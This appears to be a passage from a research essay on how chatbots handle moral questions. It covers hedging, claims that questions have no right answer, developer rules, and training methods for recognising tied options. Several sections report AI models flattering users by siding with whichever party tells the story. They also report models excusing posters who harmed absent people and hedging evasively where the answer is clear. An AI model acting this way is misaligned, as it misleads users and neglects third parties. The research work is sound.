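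Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three fairly small open models to apply a single ethical theory to slightly different versions of the same scenario. Depending on the theory and the scenario, up to 78% of the comparisons between answers showed a contradiction. For a model this inconsistent, "I don't have a settled view" would be more honest than "I'd rather not share my view", which misleadingly implies that it has one.

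### How often models hedge

No one seems to have published a count of how often chatbots, in ordinary use, say that a moral question has no right answer, but researchers have measured broader habits. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models between March and September 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for advice and used an AI judge to mark each reply as indirect if it hedged or made vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance. The judge marked 84% of the models' replies as indirect, compared with 21% of replies written by people. The gap between model and human replies was 78 percentage points for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-5.

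We can learn little about moral questions from these figures. Many of the requests weren't about right and wrong. One came from a married woman with a baby who wanted to be more confident when making friends. The label also groups together reticence, lists of unweighed considerations, claims that there is no answer, and ordinary politeness such as "you might consider apologising".

A second, more relevant set of prompts contains 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole" in which the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models were indirect 57 percentage points more often than the top-voted human comments on these posts. In one post, a man had spent almost two months asking a woman out while she kept dodging, and he was getting fed up. A commenter told him that if someone doesn't say yes, the answer is no. Llama 4 Scout offered "a neutral and empathetic perspective", answered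 "Not necessarily", and added that it is natural to develop feelings. Neutrality was out of place because the woman had made her wishes fairly plain.

The comparison exaggerates how evasive models are, though. People go to this forum to give verdicts, and a blunt comment is more likely to reach the top. A friend who answered the same man in person would probably hedge more than the commenter did.

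Cheng and colleagues also tried telling models to be less indirect "when it is appropriate to do so". On the advice requests, GPT-4o went from being indirect 78 points more often than people to 14 points less often. The models generally applied such instructions to nearly every prompt or to almost none, and there is no sign that GPT-4o got better at identifying which questions called for hedging.

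Some of the hedging may come from people's ratings. Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of replies in datasets that developers use to train models on human preferences. In 1,445 pairs about advice, 58% of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from a dataset meant to make models helpful and harmless, the figures were 47% and 41%. These gaps are small, but *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* conjectures the opposite, that training on preferences penalises noncommittal answers. Both could be partly right, since raters might want a definite choice about the gang leader and his hostages but a gentler reply when they ask about their own marriage.

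### Agreeing with both sides of a quarrel

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. *Moral sycophancy* is the tendency to take the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. Cheng and colleagues measured this with 1,591 forum posts in which readers had sided with the author. They had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. Each model then judged both versions and could answer only that the narrator was in the wrong or was not.

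On average, the models told both narrators that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. In one quarrel about birth control, a mother told her daughter that she was young and stupid and knew nothing, and the daughter then refused to help her. GPT-4o told both women that they weren't in the wrong, while Gemini said that only the mother was.

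GPT-4o gave each of them a verdict in her favour and told neither that the question had no right answer, so within a single conversation this looks more like overclaiming certainty. The trouble appears only if the two compare answers, because they might then conclude from the conflicting verdicts that the question has no right answer. The conflict shows only that GPT-4o's verdict depended on who was telling the story.

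The 48% figure also needs some care, because a model that judged neither the mother nor the daughter to be at fault would have to clear both, and the test would count it as sycophantic. The forum has a separate verdict for quarrels in which nobody is to blame, but the test doesn't offer it. Cheng and colleagues say that people would endorse only one side whatever their norms, which overlooks people who would blame no one. Still, the forum picked a side in all of these quarrels, so a model that clears both sides in nearly half of them is too lenient by the forum's standards, even if its verdicts aren't flattery.

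Another of their results suggests that flattery is only part of the explanation. They rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. The share of quarrels in which Llama 3.3 70B offered emotional validation to both sides fell from 57% to 4%, yet it still cleared both sides 68% of the time, compared with 67% before. GPT-4o's rate of clearing both fell only from 40% to 35%. So the models became much less warm, but their verdicts hardly changed. The models may have believed whichever account they read. That isn't always a mistake, since the mother's version could leave out facts that the daughter's includes. A careful adviser would say, "From what you've told me, you weren't in the wrong, but I've only heard your side."

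*FIGS* (2026) also criticizes the benchmark, arguing that its scorers for single replies count warmth as sycophancy. In *FIGS*, cold replies designed to keep those scores low passed, but most failed the paper's own test of whether a reply offers a suitable amount of validation. The objection doesn't apply to the test with two narrators, which *FIGS* describes as a more direct measure of whether a model's endorsement depends on the user.

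The rates probably vary with the model and with how people use it. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, Wang extended the test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, and found less moral sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chat apps with the interfaces that programmers use. Companies often tune their apps for warmth and rapport, so results from one type of access may not carry over to the other.

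Sycophancy can also produce something close to a no-answer claim. Cheng (2025) imagines a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong", and a model that replies, "Your actions make sense. You did what is right for you." The words "for you" suggest that the user's own standard is the only one. When an honest verdict would displease the user, a model may please them more by saying that nobody can judge. If so, a model that learns to please people will make no-answer claims mostly when the person asking is at fault, which is when the claims are least likely to be true. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

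### What developers ask for

In their published rules, Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models to be reticent on many moral questions, but the reasons they give are mostly about the model's role.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and shouldn't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks what it thinks about abortion, it may decline to say while acknowledging that it has a view. This reticence mainly applies to questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, and the constitution explicitly rules out false balance.

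OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asked the model to describe laws, norms and different perspectives on most ethical questions without taking a definite stance. It asked the model to call something wrong only if it violated fundamental human rights. Read literally, these rules treat the £200 debt differently from Claude's. Claude has no reason to be reticent, since hardly anyone would dispute that you should repay it, but OpenAI's model should have stayed neutral because keeping your flatmate's money doesn't violate a fundamental human right. OpenAI presumably didn't intend that, and told its models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter.

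OpenAI replaced that edition in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the new rules yet.

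The new edition's reasons concern what a model should do for people. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user still decides whether to send it. When discussing which instructions a model should obey, OpenAI has also said that it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

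All of these are reasons for reticence even when a question has a right answer. A civil servant at a benefits office may be certain that a policy is unjust, and may be correct, but most people would still think she shouldn't lecture claimants about it. Her silence isn't evidence that the question has no right answer. Anthropic also doesn't suggest that moral questions lack right answers when it says it wants Claude to act well under moral uncertainty. OpenAI's ambiguous phrase about answers "upon which everyone can agree", quoted earlier, comes closest to giving the lack of a right answer as a reason for reticence.

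Both companies also ask their models to be honest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's standard as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that says "I try not to take sides on this" meets that standard and stays just as neutral as one that says "there's no right answer".

The rules can't tell a model which questions count as contested. A commentary in Lawfare objects that the values in Claude's constitution are those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Most Swedes and most Nigerians think the morality of homosexuality is settled, but they hold opposite views. A model that is reticent about it will seem evasive in both countries, while one that answers plainly has to contradict most people in one of them. Developers can reasonably choose reticence, but as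 Dworkin argued, such disagreement doesn't show that the question has no answer.

### Does hearing "no right answer" make people behave worse?

If the chatbot persuades you that there is no right answer about the loan, your flatmate may lose £200. More generally, people who keep hearing such claims might take morality less seriously. Psychologists published two sets of experiments related to this in 2013.

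In *Exposure to Moral Relativism Compromises Moral Behavior*, Rai and Holyoak (2013) had people read arguments for relativism or for moral absolutism. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat in a raffle. In a second experiment, people who read a relativist definition of morality said they would be more willing to commit petty theft.

In *Moral Realism as Moral Motivation*, Young and Durwin (2013) worked with a street canvasser collecting for a charity for poor children. The canvasser first asked some passersby a question that suggested there are moral facts, and asked others a question that suggested there are none. People who heard the question suggesting there are moral facts were about twice as likely to donate as people who heard the opposite question or neither question.

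That last comparison matters a great deal for chatbots. If denying moral facts made people less generous, those who heard the denial should have given less than those who heard nothing, but they didn't. So the experiment is evidence that affirming moral facts can encourage giving, but not that denying them does harm, which only the raffle clearly suggests.

We should be cautious about the raffle result as well. In a similar and much better-known experiment, Vohs and Schooler reported in 2008 that people cheated more after reading a passage against free will, but larger replications failed to find the effect. A short text about the foundations of ethics may be too weak to change how honest people are. Before citing the 2013 results as a reason to restrict no-answer claims, a developer should want to see them replicated in large samples with the analysis fixed in advance.

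Even a robust effect might not carry over to chatbots. The participants were exposed to a theory about all of morality, whereas a model that calls the choice between two kidney patients a tie makes a claim about one question, and can add that bribing the surgeon would be wrong. The experiments are a better guide to what might happen if a model gave relativist replies to everything, including theft and cruelty, but neither experiment tested the long exposure that this would involve.

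### Victims who aren't in the conversation

Neglect of a victim is a more direct harm, and we can see how it happens without a theory of motivation. The woman who kept dodging the man's invitations wasn't in the conversation. If a model tells him that these things are complicated and nobody can say who is right, it removes a reason for him to stop, and she suffers for it. In another post, a man had been pretending to his girlfriend of two years that he was unemployed. GPT-4o told him that he wasn't in the wrong and that he seemed to want to understand "the true dynamics" of the relationship. His girlfriend might have disagreed, but she wasn't in the conversation either.

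Cheng and colleagues note that a friend who gives advice about a quarrel often has to consider everyone involved, because the friend will see them again. A chatbot has no such ties. In the cases where the forum blamed the poster, the models validated the poster's feelings or perspective 50 percentage points more often than people did. The scorer counts sympathy as validation, so not all of these replies excused the poster. But the experiments mentioned earlier, in which a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict, suggest that being excused affects what people do next. Those experiments tested approval, not claims that a question has no answer. Telling users that nobody can judge them would probably have a similar effect, though perhaps a weaker one, because it doesn't tell them they were right.

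Telling someone that a moral question has no right answer can also stop them from thinking when they would have found one. For example, a junior engineer might discover that her manager, who was kind to her when her father died, has been signing off fire-safety inspections without doing them. She asks a chatbot whether she should report him. If it replies that loyalty and duty conflict and there is no right answer, she may stop there. If it asks who uses the building instead, she might remember that one floor is a nursery, and the question would no longer seem hard.

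How often this happens is unknown, but researchers could fairly easily test whether a no-answer claim stops people from thinking. They could give everyone the same discussion of a dilemma, but end it with "I'm not sure" for some people, "people disagree about this" for others and "there is no right answer" for the rest. They could then count how many people in each group ask for another fact before deciding.

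### When the question leaves the weights open

Hedging has a serious defence. Many moral questions mention several values without specifying how much each one matters, so a model that gives a single verdict has to decide that itself. The user may not notice, and might have weighed the values differently.

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, develops this argument. He calls a prompt *semantically underdetermined* when the facts and premises in it are compatible with more than one answer. Faced with such a prompt, he argues, a model can't have all three of these:

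- **Strong correctness:** the answer follows from the premises.
- **Strict non-bias:** the model doesn't favour one candidate answer unless the premises support doing so.
- **Decisive utility:** the model gives a concrete answer.

His main example is a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while Student B has 8.7 and severe need. A rule that rewards merit picks A, and a rule that rewards need picks B. A combined rule gives each student the score

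α × grades + (1 − α) × need,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on grades. The prompt doesn't specify α, so a model that names a student has assumed something about it. Venugopal concludes that hedging on ethical questions isn't merely evasive and may be what correctness requires.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from his strict definitions. If the premises support neither student, a model that names one gives an answer that doesn't follow from them and favours that student without support. By those definitions the answer is both incorrect and biased, so a decisive answer has only one of the three properties. The more interesting question is whether a good answer has to meet such strict standards.

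This definition seems too strict for ethics. "A teenager is tormenting a neighbour's dog for fun. Is that wrong?" doesn't include the premise that an animal's pain matters, so by this definition the question is underdetermined and a model ought to hedge. Venugopal avoids the same result for the capital of France by letting the model add what it knows about the world. If a model may add the fact that Paris is the capital, it is hard to see why it may not add the judgment that cruelty is wrong, which is at least as well supported as many facts about geography. The scholarship question is different mainly because informed people weigh merit and need differently, rather than because the prompt is short.

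Sometimes a model doesn't need to know the weights. Suppose we put grades and need on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the students score 0.95 and 0.87 for grades, and let moderate need count as 0.5 and severe need as 1. (The need scores are invented, and other scales would give other results.) A then comes out ahead only if

0.95α + 0.5(1 − α) > 0.87α + (1 − α),

which means that α has to be above about 0.86. So A should get the scholarship only if grades matter more than six times as much as need. If every reasonable view puts α somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, B wins on all of them, and the model can simply recommend B while admitting that it doesn't know the exact weights.

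If the reasonable weights do fall on both sides of 0.86, the model should give a conditional answer, such as "B, unless this scholarship is almost entirely about grades." Venugopal recommends either answering this way or asking for the missing criterion. If the user needs a decision, he would let the model recommend one and state its assumptions. These responses are usually better than a bare refusal because the user learns what the choice depends on. A scholarship committee may also have the authority to set α, in which case the missing weight is a fact about its policy and the model should ask for it.

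None of this supports a no-answer claim. There may be a correct α even though the user didn't give one. Venugopal warns that a model that calls both options "equally good" may be making an unsupported claim. On the invented scale, the students are level only when α is almost exactly 0.86, so "they're equally deserving" would be one of the answers least likely to be true. To claim that the students are on a par, the model would need an argument about merit and need that gives it reason to think weights on both sides of 0.86 are permissible.

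The kidney question fits this pattern. If a model can't determine how many extra years of life should outweigh two dependants, it can say, "If responsibility for dependants counts for less than three extra years of life, then A. If it counts for more, then B." This assumes no weights and lets B's family see what the decision depended on. A conditional answer doesn't help with the £200. A model could say, "If you care about keeping your word, pay him back, and if you'd rather have the money, don't." That is transparent, but it treats wanting to keep someone else's money as a reasonable way to weigh the values.

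## Training a model to recognise that options are tied

Developers have to teach a model which options are tied, both to stop it hedging about repaying £200 and to stop it insisting that the elder child must get the concert ticket. Some standard training tools can't represent parity, but a bigger obstacle is that most available training signals come from how people vote.

### One score for each answer

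Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings often begin by training a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. It gives each answer a single score, and the *Bradley–Terry formula* turns two scores into a prediction. If *a* is e raised to the power of A's score, and *b* is e raised to the power of B's, then

P(A preferred) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

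Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. The formula has no outcome in which the rater calls a tie.

In 1970, Davidson added one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, apply his version to language models:

P(A preferred) = *a* / (*a* + *b* + 2ν√(*ab*))

P(tie) = 2ν√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + 2ν√(*ab*))

The number ν (nu) controls how common ties are. When *a* and *b* are equal, the chance of a tie is 2ν*a* / (2*a* + 2ν*a*), which simplifies to ν / (1 + ν). Chen and colleagues set ν to 1, so two equal answers tie half the time. If *a* is nine times *b*, the chance of a tie falls to 37.5%, and A wins 56% of the time.

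The extended formula still can't represent parity. Suppose the scores stand for the strength of two patients' claims to a kidney. Half of the raters call A and B a tie, and the rest split evenly between them. Under the formula, A's wins and B's wins are always in the ratio *a* to *b*, so an even split means A and B have the same score. Then A's prognosis improves by a month. If the patients were on a par, raters will be just as torn as before, so the improved A must also have the same score as B. Since both versions of A have the same score, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly over which version has the stronger claim, but nearly all of them should choose the improved one. Changing ν doesn't help, because it changes only how many raters call a tie.

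*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) rewrites the formula to show that the chance of a tie depends only on ν and the gap between the scores. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) states that different settings need different values of ν. If a single value is used, any two options with equal scores have the same chance of a tie, whatever the question is about.

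These limits matter most for a system that scores the options themselves and picks the highest. A chatbot's reward model scores replies, which can include "these two claims are on a par". That reply could score highest in the kidney case even though the formula can't represent parity between the patients. For a chatbot, the harder problem is finding raters who know when that reply should score highest.

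Suitable data are scarce too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people who supply preference data generally have to choose, and can't say that two options are incomparable. Developers also tend to discard near-ties. Chen and colleagues found a practical reason for this, since adding near-ties to the training data made a model's translations and summaries worse under an ordinary training method, though not when they used Davidson's formula. But these near-ties were pairs that automatic scoring had rated almost the same, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) notes that it had no preference data in which people had marked ties. Training on a tie label also pushes the two options' scores together, which is appropriate for equally good translations but would wrongly teach the model that two patients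 on a par are equal.

### Agents that look for the best option

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang argues that the difficulty affects AI agents in general, because their designers build them to find the best option. Wang calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better and they aren't equal, which covers both parity and incomparability. The *Identification Problem* is that current agents can't recognise such options.

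An agent with several goals usually gives each goal a weight and adds up the results. Any two totals are either equal or unequal, so the agent never finds two options incommensurable. Another method keeps every option that can't be improved on one goal without a loss on another. Researchers have used this method to compare policies for allocating donated livers, where sharing organs over longer distances helps sicker patients but increases transport time. The method rules out bad policies, but the options it keeps may be equal or incommensurable, or one may be much better than another. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option does better on one goal, so the method keeps both.

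People's choices don't reveal incommensurability. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it at random, or found the choice hard and then reasoned their way to a preference. A model that learns only that they went to Lisbon can't tell which.

Wang accepts that a language model can call a user's choice between holidays hard and explain why, but doesn't think the model faces the choice, since it won't be going on the holiday. For a user who wants sound moral advice, whether the model is right to call a choice hard matters more. Wang thinks that training a model to get this right is possible in principle but not feasible in practice. Researchers would need many respondents who could distinguish incommensurability from indifference and from uncertainty. Few people have practised this, and a panel of experts wouldn't represent everyone else.

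Part of this task may be easier than Wang suggests. Researchers could ask ordinary people whether A or B has the stronger claim, whether an extra month would strengthen A's claim, and whether A with the extra month would have a stronger claim than B. The answers would help to separate exact ties from everything else without anyone having to learn a new concept. They wouldn't separate parity from ignorance or vagueness, because all three produce the same pattern of answers.

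### An ensemble of weights

Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models, each with a slightly different but permissible weighting of the agent's goals. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models rank the options differently, the agent treats the choice as hard.

Suppose A would gain three more years from the kidney than B would, and three reward models assign B's dependants values equivalent to 2, 3.5 and 5 years. The first model scores A higher and the other two score B higher, so the agent flags the choice. An extra month for A changes none of these rankings, as the small-improvement test requires. With ten extra years for A, all three models would score A higher. Every model would give two identical patients equal scores, so the agent could also recognise an exact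 tie.

The weakness is in choosing the weights. If B's dependants should count for exactly 3.5 years and the developers don't know it, the same three models will disagree in the same way, and the agent will report a hard choice when B has the stronger claim. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from engineering methods that assume there is a correct weight to find. But the distinction depends on what the developers believe about the weights, and the agent's output doesn't show whether they are right. Before the ensemble can identify a hard choice, someone has to decide which weights are permissible, which is most of the original moral question. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and hasn't tested it.

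An agent that could identify hard choices would still face the *Resolution Problem*. A person can resolve a hard choice by rethinking their priorities until they prefer one option. An agent can pick at random, but Wang argues that no known technology lets it revise its own goals as people do. Wang adds that we might not want it to, because it could end up with goals that conflict with ours. The problem is less pressing for a chatbot that gives advice, since the user can resolve the choice.

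### Flagging hard choices for a person

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices. When one arises, she writes in a passage quoted by Wang, "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which she and her colleagues are building simplified prototypes. In recruitment, for example, the software would compare candidates by stated criteria and flag those who are on a par. The hiring committee would then clarify what matters most, and its answer would affect both the appointment and how the software works in future. The team is also developing an app that uses a language model to identify a user's hard choices, go through the values at stake and ask what the user is willing to commit to.

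Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify what kind of AI she means, and that she overlooks that advanced language models can describe a choice as hard. The Oxford project partly addresses this, since it covers both recruitment software and an app built on a language model. It also weakens Wang's complaint that Chang has no constructive proposal, though a plan for prototypes isn't evidence that they will flag the right cases.

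Wang also objects that Chang doesn't explain why machines need this ability. We have used software without it for decades, and a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. Chang could reply that flagging hard choices is useful wherever people have time to respond, as in hiring. Wang concedes that older software was less general and more closely supervised, so its inability to recognise hard choices mattered less.

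Wang also argues that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, whereas AI systems don't respond to reasons. But a flagging system only has to detect the choices in which *our* reasons leave more than one option open, and it might do so without having reasons of its own.

Neither philosopher has shown how to detect those choices reliably. Some mistakes would do little harm, because a hiring committee would probably want to see the uncertain cases as well. A mistake is more serious if the software labels two candidates as on a par when it merely lacks information. The committee might then commit itself to valuing originality over experience, even though a call to a former employer would have shown that one candidate had invented her experience.

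### Training on people's votes

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) used the two *Scruples* datasets, which contain forum stories and pairs of unrelated actions. They turned each item into a yes-or-no question and compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it. They then trained three small open models on the distributions of people's answers and repeated the comparison on new items.

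The main measure, *cross-entropy*, penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that people chose. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave each of two options a 50% probability would score 0.693.

| Model | Pairs, before | Pairs, after | Stories, before | Stories, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
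| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

On the pairs of actions, two of the three models did slightly worse after training than a model that always answers 50–50. All three had done worse before training, and had occasionally given high confidence to an answer that most people rejected. Zephyr, for example, gave a 98% probability that sharing amateur piano recordings was less ethical than being angry with a boyfriend for not trusting you, and 80% of people disagreed. So the training may have made the models less confident in general rather than better at identifying the divisive pairs. The results for the stories are better, especially for Llama. A second measure, of how well the models matched the whole spread of votes, improved by 5–32%.

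This method trains a model to match the vote share, so it can't teach the difference between a contested question and a tied one. Senthilkumar and colleagues also reduced the forum's verdicts to "right" and "wrong", so the models couldn't learn when voters had blamed nobody or everybody.

*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict and explain human disagreement in detecting sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. For each text, the model gave a label, a reason for the label, features of the text that might make people disagree, and a confidence between 50% and 100%. It earned more reward the closer its confidence was to the share of annotators who chose its label. The researchers report that the model's stated uncertainty matched human disagreement better after training.

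Explaining *why* people disagree could help with moral questions, because a missing fact calls for a different reply from a conflict of values. But this reward makes "confidence" mean agreement among people. A model that was certain opinion was evenly divided would have to report its lowest confidence, as would a model that had no idea what people thought.

### Sampling people's values

*Dynamic Moral Profiling*, from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, also aims at vote shares, but it changes the model's prompts and leaves the model itself alone. Russo and colleagues tested it on 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", with 51,776 human judgments. It works like this:

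1. Sort the values that people mention in their reasons into 60 groups, such as honesty, autonomy and compassion.
2. Estimate how often people appeal to each value in dilemmas on a given topic.
3. For each dilemma, draw as many random value profiles as there are human judgments. A profile might contain three values, each with a weight.
4. Put each profile in a prompt, ask the model for a verdict based on it, and count the verdicts.

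Without the profiles, the best method was to pool the verdicts of several models. The share of "acceptable" verdicts then differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average. Profiling reduced the gap to 8 points, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. With profiling, the models also drew on a wider range of values. Their ten most common values made up 51.3% of all the values they mentioned, down from 81.6%. The figure for people was 35.2%.

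The test probably made the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers estimated how often people appeal to each value from all the reasons in the dataset, apparently including those for the dilemmas they tested. The method also works only over many queries. A user who asks once gets the verdict of one random profile, with no sign that another profile would have reversed it. Russo and colleagues suggest combining several perspectives in a single reply.

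With some changes, this method could help a model distinguish contested questions from tied ones. Like the reward models in Wang's ensemble, the profiles show whether a verdict depends on how someone weighs the values. If an action is judged wrong under every profile, the weights don't matter. If the profiles lead to different verdicts, the weights matter, but the question may still have a right answer. Russo and colleagues sample values by how often people mention them, but a popular value can be irrelevant or deserve little weight. The model would need profiles that were all defensible to support a claim that a question has no right answer. The researchers also left out verdicts that nobody, or everybody, was at fault, which are the verdicts most like a judgment that neither side was in the right.

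### Adding noise

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 32 open models less certain about self-driving-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine by applying *dropout* at rates of 5% and 10% while the models answered. Dropout randomly switches off some of the connections a network uses to relate words to one another, and developers normally use it only during training.

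They measured nine preferences in each model, such as how strongly it favoured the young over the old or pedestrians over passengers, and compared them with the human averages. At the 10% rate, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human averages, seven moved further away and one didn't change. Llama 3.1 70B's distance fell from 0.703 to 0.550, while Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 0.958 to 1.066.

The models probably did not become less sure about individual cases. Kwon and colleagues split a model's total uncertainty into its average uncertainty within each scenario and the variation in its answers between scenarios. Only the variation increased. Suppose a model gives swerving a 90% probability in each of two scenarios. Its total uncertainty is 0.47 bits, all of it within the scenarios. If it switches to 90% in one and 10% in the other, the total rises to 1 bit, but the model is as sure about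 each scenario as before. Because dropout is random, some of the extra variation may be noise.

Moving closer to people also doesn't show that a model has learned to hesitate. Without dropout, Qwen3 8B tended to save fewer people, and with dropout it favoured saving more, so it improved on a fairly clear kind of case. The target here is people's average preferences, which is cruder than the vote on each question, and the random noise contains no information about which questions are contested or tied. Kwon and colleagues think that models should ideally learn moral uncertainty from their training data.

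### Rewarding accurate confidence

The most promising method rewards a model for stating accurate probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* as well, and subtract a Brier penalty:

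reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it reports 70%, but only 0.40 if it claims to be certain. It also has no reason to give a bad answer just to be accurately unsure of it, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns at most 0.09.

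Damani and colleagues tested this on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On other kinds of question, the error was 0.21 against 0.46, a large improvement that still leaves a lot of misplaced confidence.

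The choice of scoring rule also affects the result. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast real events with five different rules. In theory, all five reward honest probabilities equally well, but the model trained on the Brier score was best at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, while the one trained on a logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

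On moral questions, what a model learns depends on which answer the developer counts as correct. If that is the majority's answer, the model learns to be certain of it. If it is the answer of one randomly chosen person, the model learns the share of people who give each answer. If "there is no single right answer" is one of the possible answers, and the labels are true, the model learns to report how likely it is that the question has no single right answer.

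Of the methods here, only this last version could directly teach a model the difference between contested and tied questions. A developer might include interracial marriage, which divided Americans in 1991 but has a right answer. The concert ticket could be included too, as a question with no right answer that few people would argue about. A model couldn't get both right by treating disagreement as a sign of indeterminacy. But no one can supply a label for the original choice between A and B, so the model would have to extend what it learned from easier cases. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar questions are a reason for caution about whether it would do so correctly.

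*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to questions with several correct answers. The model lists a few answers and gives a separate confidence for each. On medical cases, it found more of the plausible diagnoses than a single-answer model sampled three times, but its first answer was correct less often (43% versus 55%).

When several answers can be correct, the confidences don't have to add up to 100%. A model could give 90% confidence that giving the kidney to A is permissible and 90% that giving it to B is. Its confidence that both are permissible would then have to be at least 80%. In a strict dilemma, both figures would be low. But if both were 50%, we couldn't tell whether the model was treating exactly one choice as permissible, or giving even odds that both were or neither was. Developers would still need to ask separately how likely the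 question is to have a single right answer.

### How training can produce the right rate on the wrong questions

Suppose a training set contains 200 moral questions, 60 of which are indeterminate. A model that gives every question a 30% chance of being indeterminate is calibrated, but it doesn't help identify which questions are indeterminate. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports calibration error but doesn't use it to choose between methods. A better model might give an 80% chance to 50 of the questions, 40 of which are indeterminate, and about 13% to the other 150, 20 of which are indeterminate. Both models are calibrated, but the better one has an average squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the first. A Brier reward therefore favours the better model, whereas a reward for making no-answer claims 30% of the time would score accurate claims and random ones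 equally.

A model can also learn to use a question's topic as a shortcut if every tied question in the training set is about two people who need the same thing and every clear one is about cruelty or theft. It might then call a tie between two kidney patients even when one is both younger and responsible for a family. Or it might learn to say that controversial questions have no right answer, and miss the ties that nobody argues about. False ties and missed ties can cancel out in the total, so a model can report ties at a believable rate but on the wrong questions, as the kidney models did when they learned to flip coins mostly over the wrong patients. Developers can make such shortcuts less useful by training on pairs of questions in which one fact changes the answer. In one version, two children could be equally deserving of a concert ticket, while in the other, one of them went to a concert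 last week.

Even a model that has learned the right features can overestimate the chance of a tie if ties are more common in training than in use. Suppose half of the training questions are tied, and a certain feature is four times as common in tied questions as in the rest. A training question with that feature has an 80% chance of being tied. If only 2% of users' questions are tied, the chance for a user's question with the same feature is about 8%. A model that still estimates 80% will claim far too often that a question has no right answer, even though it was perfectly calibrated on its training questions.

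## Testing whether a model tells clear, contested and tied cases apart

A model that said "there is no right answer" to every moral question would do very well on most tests of moral consistency, because it would give the same reply however the question was worded and whichever side of a dispute was asking. To detect such a model, a tester has to include changes to the question that should change the answer, and cases where the reply is plainly false.

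### Rewording and reordering a case

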